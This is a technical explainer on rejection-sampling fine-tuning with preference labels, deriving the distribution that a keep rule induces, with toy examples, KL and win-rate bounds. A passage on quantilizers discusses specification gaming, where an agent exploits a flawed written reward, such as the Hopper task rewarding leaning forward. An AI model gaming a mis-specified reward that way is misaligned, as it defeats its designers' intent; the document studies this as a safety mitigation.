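# Filtering fine-tuning data by pairwise preference labels: how the selection rule changes what a model learns

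## Sampling, labelling and keeping: the procedure and the terms it needs

Preference filtering fine-tunes a language model on a selection of model-written responses. A developer has a model write several responses to each prompt in a large set. A labeller (a person, another model or a fixed rule) marks which of two responses is better. The developer then applies a rule that keeps some of the responses, and trains the model further on those. Most developers call this rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its area. RLHF trains a model to score well on a learned measure of what people prefer.

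### Models as distributions, and what fine-tuning does to them

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model answers the same prompt many times, the frequency of each response will approach p(y|x). *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how further training changes reasoning, defines a language model as a map from each prompt to a distribution over responses.

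The base model is the model that writes the candidate responses. "Base" refers to its role in the procedure, so it may already have had extensive training. Its distribution depends on the sampling settings, especially the temperature. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, which makes rare responses more common. p(y|x) therefore means the distribution at the settings in use.

Real models can write more responses than anyone could list, so a toy case with three is easier to follow. The prompt, which Lambert uses in *Lecture 2* of his course on the same subject, is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Suppose the base model only ever writes one of these:

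- A, a vague remark about light and the atmosphere, with probability 0.5;
- B, which names scattering but does not explain it, with probability 0.3;
- C, which explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, with probability 0.2.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset of prompts with responses and adjusts the model's parameters θ, in small gradient steps from where they stand, to raise

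Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

the total log-probability of the given responses. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Usually only the tokens of the response count in the sum, as Lambert notes, so the model learns to answer prompts and not to write them.

Say the dataset holds ten responses to the sky prompt: two As, three Bs and five Cs. The base model gives them a total log-probability of 2 ln 0.5 + 3 ln 0.3 + 5 ln 0.2, about −13.05. No distribution over the three responses can do better than −10.30, and the one that reaches this figure has probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are just the frequencies in the data. Quality has no term of its own in the sum. A bad response in the dataset pulls up its own probability exactly as a good one would, and a discarded response is merely absent. Any effect of preference labels has to come through the choice of data. (A real model shares its parameters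 across many thousands of prompts and seldom meets the same response twice, so it comes near the frequencies and does not match them.)

### Preference pairs, win rate and KL divergence

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe such data as draws from four distributions: one over prompts, one for each of the two responses, and one for the label given the prompt and both responses. The developer chooses the prompts and the models that write the responses, but cannot directly set the label distribution, which depends on whoever or whatever does the labelling. The label has a distribution because labellers disagree with one another and with themselves. In the simplest case, both responses come independently from the base model.

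In the toy case, the labeller always prefers C to both A and B, always prefers B to A, and tosses a coin when the two responses are identical. A response's average preference, w(x,y), is the chance that the labeller prefers it to a fresh response from the base model. For instance, B beats A, which makes up half of the base model's output, and ties with itself, which makes up three tenths, so its average preference is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

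| Response | Base probability p | Average preference w |
|---|---|---|
| A, vague | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, names scattering | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| C, explains scattering | 0.2 | 0.90 |

The win rate of a model is how often the labeller prefers its response to one from the base model, which is the same quantity averaged over the responses it writes. A model with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a win rate of 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.695. The base model has a win rate of 0.5, as any model does against itself. A model that always wrote C would have a win rate of 0.9, the highest possible here because the base model sometimes writes C too.

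Zhang and Ranganath prove that, among ways of scoring a model from preference data alone, only win rate meets two conditions. First, with the prompt and both responses fixed, the score must rise with the probability that the labeller prefers the model's response. Second, prompts, the model's responses and its opponent's responses must each count in proportion to how often they occur. Win rate is unique up to the choice of an increasing function applied to the preference probability. It is therefore the right measure of success by the labeller's standards, which other people may not share. For example, a labeller who favours long answers will give long-winded models a high win rate.

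Win rate also leaves open how far the model moved to get there. The usual measure of that is the KL divergence of the new distribution q from the base distribution p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y|x) ln [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ],

in units called nats. It is zero when the two are equal. For the model with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 it comes to 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.5 ln 2.5 = 0.275, and for the model that always writes C it is ln 5, about 1.61. The move from a win rate of 0.5 to 0.695 thus takes 0.275 nats, and the move from there to 0.9, about the same size, takes another 1.33. The figure of 0.275 has in fact come up already: the ten responses in the fine-tuning example gained 2.75 in total log-probability, which is 0.275 each.

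The divergence is infinite if q gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under p. Selection cannot cause this, because a rule can only keep responses the base model generated.

### The steps

1. Choose the prompts. The simplest course is to reuse the ones from an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting.

2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the base model. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as the common range, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, because too few samples make the selection noisy.

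3. Label them. Very often the labeller is a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, r(x,y), and the response with the higher number wins the pair. Developers usually train reward models on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which y beats y₀ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y₀))), so that a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning. Other labellers read both responses together. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a judge model that reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. It does so twice, with the order swapped, because position alone can sway the verdict. (NVIDIA used these verdicts for reinforcement learning, but they would serve a filter equally well.) Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, so the team compared each response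 only with its neighbour in a ring, which takes 16 comparisons.

4. Keep some. The filter, or selection rule, decides from the prompt, the two responses and the label whether a response stays, and it may involve chance. It might keep the winner of each pair, or the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n), or everything that passes a test. The share that it keeps is the keep rate: one half for the winner of each pair, one tenth for the best of ten. Whether the rule works prompt by prompt also matters. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt represents every prompt once. Taking the five best scores overall gives one prompt two places and leaves another with none.

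5. Fine-tune on the kept responses, with the same maximum-likelihood objective as before.

Without the last step, the procedure only chooses which answer to give. For example, a service can sample n responses to a user's question and return the best one without changing the underlying model.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the general concept of rejection sampling to John von Neumann in 1951. Statisticians use it to sample from a distribution q when they can only draw from another distribution p but know the ratio q/p. They find a constant M that q/p never exceeds, draw a sample y from p, and accept it with probability q(y)/(M p(y)). The accepted samples follow q exactly, and on average one draw in M is accepted.

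For example, if the target probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their ratios to the toy base model's probabilities are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so M is 2.5. The sampler accepts A with probability 0.16, B with probability 0.4 and C always. Out of 100 draws, it keeps on average 8 As, 12 Bs and 20 Cs, which matches the target proportions.

Language-model developers work in the opposite direction, picking a rule for keeping responses and accepting whatever distribution results. Lambert draws the parallel by treating "high-quality completions" as the target distribution, but nobody has written that distribution down, so nobody can compute acceptance probabilities from it. Under best-of-n, a sampled response does not have a fixed chance of acceptance. C is always kept, but B is kept only if there is no C in the same batch.

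Some current work comes close to the strict meaning. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) studies models that reorder lists of items. The model writes eight responses per prompt, and the filter keeps the first that passes an automatic check, or drops the prompt if all eight fail. This is equivalent to accepting passing responses with probability one and failing ones with probability zero, so for each remaining prompt the kept response follows the base distribution restricted to passing responses. Although this distribution is known exactly, the method did not work. At 1.7 billion parameters, no checkpoint beat the starting model on the development set, and at 8 billion, the chosen checkpoint scored 0.211 on the test set against the starting model's 0.237.

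### From Llama 2 to current reports

The practice developed in two settings, one using reward models and the other using problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert lists WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer of 2021, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant of 2022 among the early systems that used it with reward models. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023) then formalized the method. For checkable problems, STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) sample solutions, keep the correct ones and train on them, over several rounds. According to *B-STaR* (2024), each round samples from the newest model but trains again from scratch. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" to Yuan and colleagues (2023), and defines it as generating samples, selecting among them with a general selection function, and fine-tuning on those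 selected.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used the reward-model version to train a widely used family of chat models. For each prompt, the team sampled K responses, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on it. This was their only RLHF method until the fourth of five versions, after which they also ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on the fine-tuned model. The team generated samples only with the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the selected responses. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), K was typically between 10 and 30. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept correct responses instead of top-scoring ones, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples this way.

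*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) gives a full selection rule for fine-tuning data, used to train a vision-language model for agents that act in physical surroundings. The generator, a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning, wrote four responses to each query. A response was kept only if its answer met a task-specific threshold and a critic model found its reasoning coherent, free of repetition and grounded in the image. The filter also favoured queries on which the surviving responses agreed. About a million examples passed. The team then fine-tuned a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning, rather than the generator itself, on these examples mixed with other data.

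For the chat data in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), GLM-5, another developer's model, generates multiple candidates for each turn, and a preference model picks the best one. The report doesn't give the number of candidates. In the terms defined above, the base model is GLM-5. For graphics-processor code, the same report describes a different rule, which discards programs that fail to compile or compute wrong results and keeps the fastest of the rest.

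The choice of rule can matter a good deal. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 separately on 1,181 filtered examples and on the same number of unfiltered ones. The average score over five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered data and 0.421 after training on filtered data. Most of the difference between the two trained versions arose because unfiltered data lowered the score, not because filtered data raised it. The filtered version's small gain over the original model came entirely from one benchmark, a test of scientific programming, and it scored below the original on two of the others.

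Developers also disagree on what makes a good rule. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, keeps at most two fully correct responses per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) removes reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) trained models on only the correct solutions to programming problems, on all solutions and, for comparison, on only the incorrect ones. None of these teams began with a distribution and derived the rule from it, as von Neumann's method requires. But maximum likelihood pulls the model toward the frequencies in whatever data it gets, so even an arbitrary rule defines a distribution that the model is trained to match.

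## Working out which distribution the kept responses follow

A single application of Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the responses that a selection rule keeps. This is the reverse of von Neumann's sampler, which starts from a distribution and derives acceptance probabilities from it. The calculation works for any filter, even one designed without a distribution in mind. Zhang and Ranganath give the result in their Lemma G.2.

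### From a rule to its target

Fix a prompt x and follow one sampled response y through the procedure.

1. The base model writes y, with probability p(y|x).
2. It writes a second response y₀, independently of the first, with probability p(y₀|x).
3. The labeller compares the two and gives a label ℓ, which may differ from one occasion to the next.
4. The filter takes x, y, y₀ and ℓ and either keeps y or drops it, possibly by tossing a weighted coin.

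The second step is an assumption. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) allows any distribution over pairs and mentions independent draws from one model as a common choice.

Now hold y fixed and average the filter's decision over everything else that can vary, which means the other response, the label and the coin. The result is the keep probability,

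a(x,y) = Σ_y₀ p(y₀|x) Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | x, y, y₀) P(keep | x, y, y₀, ℓ).

Averaging once more, over y itself, gives the keep rate for the prompt:

α(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) a(x,y).

Bayes' rule says that the probability of y given that the filter kept it is the probability of y, times the probability of keeping it, divided by the overall probability of keeping anything. In symbols,

target(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / α(x).

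The target's win rate, also given in the lemma, follows from this formula. The labeller's tastes, the rival responses and the details of the rule affect the target only through the relative size of a(x,y). For example, a filter that keeps every winner and one that keeps a random third of the winners have the same target, though the second leaves a third as much data. A response gains probability exactly when its keep probability is above the keep rate.

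The formula also connects loose rejection sampling to the strict kind, because the kept responses follow the same distribution as if von Neumann's sampler had accepted each y with probability a(x,y). Under best-of-n, whether a response is kept depends on the rest of its batch, but averaging over possible batches gives it a definite keep probability. The same derivation works with n − 1 competing responses in place of y₀.

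Maximum likelihood training then moves the model towards the target. With unlimited data, the average loss per response equals the entropy of the target, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence of the target from the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the target. *ThinkSafe* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, uses this divergence to measure fitting error. Real training always leaves some fitting error, so the learned distribution can differ from the target.

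### An example with an unreliable labeller

In the sky example the labeller never wavered, which real labellers do. Suppose that the base model has three possible answers to a different prompt: A, which is clear and correct, B, which is correct but rambling, and C, which is muddled. It gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The labeller prefers A to B 80 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent of the time and A to C 90 percent of the time, and tosses a coin between identical answers. (A Bradley–Terry model with the first two figures would put the third at 90.3 percent, so a reward model could imitate this labeller almost perfectly.)

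The average preference for A is

w(A) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77,

and the same sum gives 0.50 for B and 0.32 for C.

If the filter keeps the winner of each pair, it keeps y exactly when the labeller prefers y to its rival, so a(x,y) = w(x,y). Every pair has one winner, so the keep rate is one half and the target is 2 p(y|x) w(x,y). The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.308, 0.500 and 0.192. If the order of the two responses can affect the labeller's choice, w must be an average over both orders.

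Counting pairs gives the same answer without Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 pairs of responses, we expect 40 to be AA, 250 BB, 90 CC, 200 AB, 120 AC and 300 BC, ignoring order. The kept response is A in all 40 AA pairs, 160 of the AB pairs and 108 of the AC pairs, for a total of 308. It is B in 250 + 40 + 210 = 500 pairs and C in 90 + 12 + 90 = 192.

The KL divergence from the base model is 0.308 ln 1.54 + 0.5 ln 1 + 0.192 ln 0.64, or about 0.047 nats. This is roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 65 percent of the time. It is small partly because 380 of the 1,000 pairs consist of two identical answers, so the label cannot favour one answer over another.

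### Rules that move the model and rules that do not

Other rules need only a different a(x,y).

| What the filter keeps | Keep probability of A, B, C | Keep rate | Target for A, B, C | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0 |
| A random half | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0 |
| The winner of each pair | 0.77, 0.50, 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.308, 0.500, 0.192 | 0.047 |
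| The loser of each pair | 0.23, 0.50, 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.092, 0.500, 0.408 | 0.054 |
| Everything except C | 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.286, 0.714, 0 | 0.357 |
| Winners, unless the winner is C | 0.77, 0.50, 0 | 0.404 | 0.381, 0.619, 0 | 0.378 |

If a filter keeps every response, the kept responses follow the base model's distribution, so fine-tuning on unlimited data would leave the model unchanged. The same is true if the filter keeps a random half. Discarding responses doesn't by itself change the distribution, so a low keep rate doesn't show that a filter has done anything useful.

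The winner and loser targets differ from the base model by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their average is

½ · 2pw + ½ · 2p(1 − w) = p,

as it must be, because the winners and losers together are simply all the samples. A rises by 0.108 among the winners and falls by 0.108 among the losers. This gives a developer a cheap check. Any trait that is commoner among the winners than among the losers, such as length or a turn of phrase, has a target probability above its base probability, by half the difference between the two groups.

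"Everything except C" ignores the label, yet it moves the model over seven times as far in KL as keeping the winners. A and B stay in their original ratio of 2 to 5. Any rule that accepts or rejects each response deterministically, based only on the response itself, also preserves the relative probabilities of the responses it accepts. Its target is the base distribution restricted to the accepted set and rescaled. *TailSFT* (2026) uses a target of this form as its ideal for the case where the starting model already has sensible relative probabilities among the good responses and the only problem is that it puts too much weight on bad ones.

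A rule can also ignore the label and still compare the two responses, for instance by keeping the longer one. The probability of keeping y is then the chance that y is longer than a fresh response, which has the same form as w but with length in place of the labeller's preference.

### What the keep rate guarantees

A developer often can't compute a(x,y), because nobody knows the labeller's preferences over every possible pair. The keep rate is much easier to get because it only requires counting, and it limits how far the target can lie from the base model even if the developer knows nothing else about the filter.

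Since a keep probability can't exceed one, Lemma G.2 gives

target(y|x) / p(y|x) = a(x,y) / α(x) ≤ 1/α(x).

If the filter keeps a fraction α of the samples, no response becomes more than 1/α times as likely. The same limit holds for any set of responses, so a behaviour with probability ε in the base distribution has probability at most ε/α in the target. For example, if one response in a thousand contains an insult and the filter keeps a tenth of the samples, at most one kept response in a hundred contains an insult, however the labeller chooses. The bound also limits how much a filter can reduce a common fault, because it caps the share of responses without the fault. If 95 percent of responses have a fault and the filter keeps half of the samples, at least 90 percent of the kept ones still have it.

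Total variation distance measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of responses. To bound it, split the samples into those the filter keeps and those it discards:

p = α · target + (1 − α) · discarded.

If a fraction α of the base model's responses is kept, the base model's distribution is p = α · target + (1 − α) · discarded, where target and discarded are the distributions of the kept and discarded responses. Keeping the winner of each pair is the case α = ½. Rearranging the equation gives p − target = (1 − α)(discarded − target). The total variation distance between any two distributions is at most 1, so the target is at most 1 − α from the base model. The KL divergence of the target from the base model is the average of ln(target/p) over the target. Since p is at least α · target, the ratio target/p is at most 1/α, and the divergence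 is at most ln(1/α).

The filter that drops C reaches all of these limits. Its keep rate is 0.7, A and B each become 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as likely, the total variation distance is 0.3 and the KL divergence is ln(1/0.7) = 0.357. A rule falls short of the KL limit whenever it keeps some responses only part of the time. The exact formula is

KL(target‖p) = ln(1/α) − Σ_y target(y|x) ln(1/a(x,y)),

where the second term is the price of indecision. For the winner rule the two terms are 0.693 and 0.646, which leaves the 0.047 found above.

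These limits hold for each prompt at its own keep rate, so the average keep rate across prompts can be misleading. A filter that keeps 99 percent of the responses to one prompt and 1 percent of the responses to another has an average keep rate of 50 percent, but it can make a response to the second prompt up to 100 times as likely.

The same inequality underlies the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the things a person might plausibly do, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This is meant to guard against the possibility that the utility function leaves something out and the highest-scoring action exploits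 the omission.

In the terms of Lemma G.2, a quantilizer is a filter with keep probability one above a threshold, zero below it, and something in between at the threshold itself if there are ties. Its keep rate is q. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the resulting property as a lemma: a q-quantilizer selects any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. So if every response y carries some unknown cost c(y) ≥ 0, then

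Σ_y target(y|x) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ_y p(y|x) c(y).

The average cost of responses drawn from the top tenth is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and for the top hundredth it is at most a hundred times. The argument doesn't use the ranking, so the same bound holds for every filter with keep rate q. Keeping the top-ranked responses also gives the highest average score of any such filter. No response can have probability above p/q in the target distribution, so the average score is highest when the best responses have probability p/q and the rest have zero.

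A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks the example's answers by average preference keeps every A, 60 percent of the Bs and no Cs. Its target distribution gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.6 and C 0, a divergence of 0.387 nats from the original distribution. Keeping the winner of each pair also discards half of the samples, but it raises the probability of A to only 0.308.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If the base model causes serious harm once in a hundred responses, a tenfold increase would mean serious harm once in ten. The guarantee also applies to only one answer at a time. At a keep rate of one half, a harm that needs ten particular answers to ten separate prompts could become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

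Carey splits an agent's performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out, and assumes that the base distribution averages at least −k on the implicit part. If the implicit part consists only of penalties, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q to it. If it can also be positive without limit, there is no guarantee, because the base distribution might contain rare large losses balanced by rare large gains, and a filter on the written reward could keep the losses and drop the gains.

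Carey also tested quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the top-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, which amounts to filtered fine-tuning. The written rewards were deliberately poor. In the Hopper task, the agent earned reward for leaning forward, although the intended goal was to move forward without falling. Reinforcement learning on the written reward did badly at the intended goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better each time. Keeping the top 1 percent of 3,835 demonstrations clearly beat imitating all of them in Hopper, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than full imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee applies to the target distribution, which Carey points out is only approximated by a network trained on a finite set of demonstrations.

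### A tighter limit for winners

A filter that keeps half of its samples can produce a KL divergence of at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats. Keeping the winner of each pair always produces a much smaller divergence, whatever labels the labeller gives.

The ratio target/p is 2w, which is at most 2, as the keep rate implied. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, find the same pattern for larger batches. When a person picks one of K samples, with probabilities that follow a generalized Bradley–Terry model, the selection multiplies each sample's base probability by a factor between 0 and K. They remark that a small K acts as regularization because it stops probability from concentrating on the highest-reward samples.

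Considering whole behaviours gives a tighter limit. The winner of a pair can show a behaviour only if at least one of the two responses does. For a behaviour with base probability ε, that happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε). So answer A, at 0.2, can reach at most 0.36, which requires a labeller who always prefers it. The largest possible gain is ε(1 − ε), which peaks at 0.25 when ε is 0.5, so keeping winners can't change the probability of any behaviour by more than 25 percentage points in one round.

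The limit on KL divergence takes more work. It follows from Lemma G.2 together with a theorem about tournaments. For the winner rule,

KL(target‖p) = Σ_y p(y|x) · 2w(x,y) ln[2w(x,y)],

which is the average of t ln t, with t = 2w, over the base model's responses. The function t ln t is convex: its graph curves upwards, so its average grows as the values of t spread out. Since w always averages to one half, the only thing left to find out is how far it can spread.

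We can treat n equally likely responses as teams in a league where each team plays every other team once. J. W. Moon proved in 1963 that the teams' expected numbers of wins are never more spread out than 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1, the totals when a strict ranking decides every match. This means that no convex function has a larger average over the expected numbers of wins than over 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) give a short proof in *To stay discovered*. It starts with any fixed set of results and changes the wins of the team with the fewest into losses, one at a time. Each change moves a win to a team that has at least as many, which never lowers the average of a convex function. Once the bottom team has no wins, the proof repeats this for the remaining team with the fewest wins, changing only its matches against the other remaining teams, until the totals are 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1.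 If the results are random, each team's expected total is an average over fixed results, and averaging the totals before applying a convex function never gives a larger value than averaging afterward.

To turn wins into average preferences, add half a win for a response meeting its own copy and divide by n. Under a strict ranking, w then takes the values 1/(2n), 3/(2n) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2n). The divergence is 0.131 nats for two responses, 0.162 for three and 0.189 for ten. As n grows, w comes to be evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the divergence approaches

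∫₀¹ 2u ln(2u) du = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193.

It never exceeds this value, because a convex function at the midpoint of an interval is no larger than its average over the interval.

The limit also applies to real responses, which aren't equally likely. In the example, we can split the three answers into ten equally likely pieces, two of A, five of B and three of C, and have the labeller toss a coin between pieces of the same answer. This changes neither w nor the divergence. Any other set of probabilities can be approximated as closely as we like in the same way.

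Moon's theorem holds for any labels, including noisy ones and circular ones, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A labeller who always ranked A above B above C would shift the example's distribution by 0.156 nats instead of 0.047. Better labels can therefore increase the shift, but only to 0.193 nats. The derivation assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the base model and that the filter keeps every winner. If the filter also drops some winners, only the general limit applies. In the example, dropping the winning Cs raises the shift to 0.378 nats.

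Zhang and Ranganath reach a similar conclusion graphically. In an environment with three responses, they compare the target of fine-tuning on winners with two exponential tilts, which multiply the base probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescale them. Maximizing a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model produces such a tilt. Fine-tuning on winners has the flattest of the three targets, which they attribute to its weights lying between 0 and 1. That can't be the full reason, since dropping C also uses only the weights 0 and 1. The tighter restriction is that the weights are average preferences, which must have a mean of one half and can't spread out more than a ranking allows.

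With their setting of β = 0.1 and average preference as the reward, the tilted distribution in the running example has probabilities 0.844, 0.142 and 0.014, which puts it about 0.99 nats from the base model. The winner rule can't move that far from the base model in one round with any labeller.

A different filter could produce the tilted distribution exactly. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes the classical method, which accepts each sample with probability exp((reward − highest reward)/β). In the example, this means keeping every A, 6.7 percent of the Bs and 1.1 percent of the Cs, or about 24 percent of all samples. But the developer would first have to know the average preferences, which takes many labels per response instead of one. A small β also means rejecting most of the samples. According to the paper, practitioners use best-of-n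 for this reason, since it always accepts a fixed fraction. The paper also shows that such methods still maximize a reshaped reward with a KL penalty. Lemma G.2 makes the reshaping explicit, since p·a/α is the base model tilted by the reward ln a(x,y) with β = 1. Under the winner rule, A leads C by 0.88 in this reward, compared with 4.5 (after dividing by β) in the tilt with β = 0.1.

### Pairs from two different models

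According to Zhang and Ranganath, existing open preference datasets often draw both responses from the same distribution, but a developer may also pair the base model with a second, perhaps stronger, model. Their Lemma G.1 covers this second setting. The proof takes the target to be proportional to p₁(y|x) w₁(x,y), where p₁ is the second model and w₁(x,y) is the chance that y beats a fresh response from the base model, p₀. This describes a filter that keeps the second model's response when it wins and keeps neither response when the base model's wins.

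Most people would read "keep the winner" as keeping it whichever model wrote it. Then the target has two parts:

target(y|x) = p₁(y|x) w₁(x,y) + p₀(y|x) w₀(x,y),

where w₀(x,y) is the chance that y beats a fresh response from the second model. The first part adds up to the second model's win rate against the base model, and the second part to the remainder.

If the second model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it beats the base model 61.7 percent of the time.

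| Training data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's responses | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Both models' responses, no selection | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Winner from either model | 0.517 | 0.385 | 0.098 |
| Second model's response, only if it wins | 0.624 | 0.324 | 0.052 |

Nearly half of A's rise from 0.2 to 0.517 comes from pooling the two models' responses, before the labels have any effect. A developer who credited the whole rise to the labels would overestimate their effect by a factor of almost two.

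Selection also favours the second model, which wrote half of the candidates but 61.7 percent of the winners. Its habits therefore become more common in the kept data. Suppose it ends every response with an offer of further help, the base model never does, and the labeller ignores these offers. They would appear in half of the candidates but 61.7 percent of the kept responses. If one model had written both responses in each pair, a habit unrelated to winning would be as common after selection as before.

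The limits from the keep rate still hold, but only relative to the pool of candidates. No response becomes more than twice as likely as it was in the pool, but the increase over the base model alone can be unlimited. The same caution applies whenever one model writes the candidates and another learns from them, as when Meta trained its smaller Llama 2 models on responses selected from the 70-billion-parameter one. Lemma G.2 describes the selected data relative to the model that wrote it, so finding how far the student has to move requires a separate calculation.

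A second model can add responses that the base model never produces, which a filter cannot do. Language models rarely assign any response a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. If the base model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts and the developer samples 30 responses, the filter has a 0.3 percent chance of receiving a correct proof.

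## Predicting the change in win rate and in any other trait

Developers usually need only simple averages over a model's target distribution, such as how often the labeller will prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, or how much longer the answers will be. These averages depend on the filter only through its keep rate and one covariance. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together.

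### Two theorems about win rate

Take one prompt. The target's win rate is the average of w over the responses in the target:

win rate = Σ_y target(y|x) w(x,y) = Σ_y p(y|x) a(x,y) w(x,y) / α(x).

The last sum is the base model's average of the product a·w. By the definition of covariance, it equals Cov(a,w) plus the average of a, which is α, times the average of w, which is one half. Dividing by α gives

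win rate = 0.5 + Cov(a,w) / α.

This is Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and Ranganath, who then average the gain over prompts. If the filter keeps the winner of each pair, a equals w and α is one half. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, so

win rate = 0.5 + 2 Var(w),

which is their Theorem 5.1.

In the example with the unreliable labeller, the average preferences of A, B and C are 0.77, 0.50 and 0.32, and their base probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The variance is 0.2 × 0.27² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.18² = 0.0243, so the theorem predicts a win rate of 0.549. Averaging the preferences over the target gives the same figure: 0.308 × 0.77 + 0.500 × 0.50 + 0.192 × 0.32 = 0.549. A variance is never negative, so keeping winners can't give a target whose win rate against the base model is below 0.5 when the same labeller judges.

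| What the filter keeps | Keep rate α | Cov(a,w) | Win rate of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loser of each pair | 0.5 | −0.0243 | 0.451 |
| A random half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The winner of each pair | 0.5 | 0.0243 | 0.549 |
| Everything except C | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.577 |
| Winners, unless the winner is C | 0.404 | 0.0416 | 0.603 |
| Every A and 60 percent of the Bs | 0.5 | 0.0540 | 0.608 |

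The filters "everything except C" and "every A and 60 percent of the Bs" have the same covariance. B's average preference is exactly one half, so the number of Bs kept does not affect the covariance. Dropping 40 percent of the Bs does lower the keep rate α from 0.7 to 0.5, which raises the gain from 0.077 to 0.108. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend stricter filters that lower the keep rate while maintaining the covariance, such as keeping only the top quantile.

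A similar formula applies to pairs from two models when the filter keeps the second model's response only if it beats the base model's. The target's win rate against the base model is the second model's win rate plus the variance of w over the second model's responses divided by that win rate. For the earlier second model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this is 0.617 + 0.0260/0.617 = 0.659, so most of the advantage over the base model existed before selection.

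### Length and other traits

The derivation never used the fact that w is a preference. It works for any number t(y) that a developer can attach to a response:

mean of t in the target = mean of t in the base model + Cov(a,t) / α.

Suppose that A, B and C are 400, 200 and 100 tokens long. The base model's mean length is 0.2 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 210 tokens. The average of w times length is 121.2, so the covariance is 121.2 − 0.5 × 210 = 16.2. Keeping winners adds twice the covariance, which raises the mean to 242.4 tokens. The mean rises because the clear answer happened to be the longest, although nobody selected for length and the labeller may not have noticed it.

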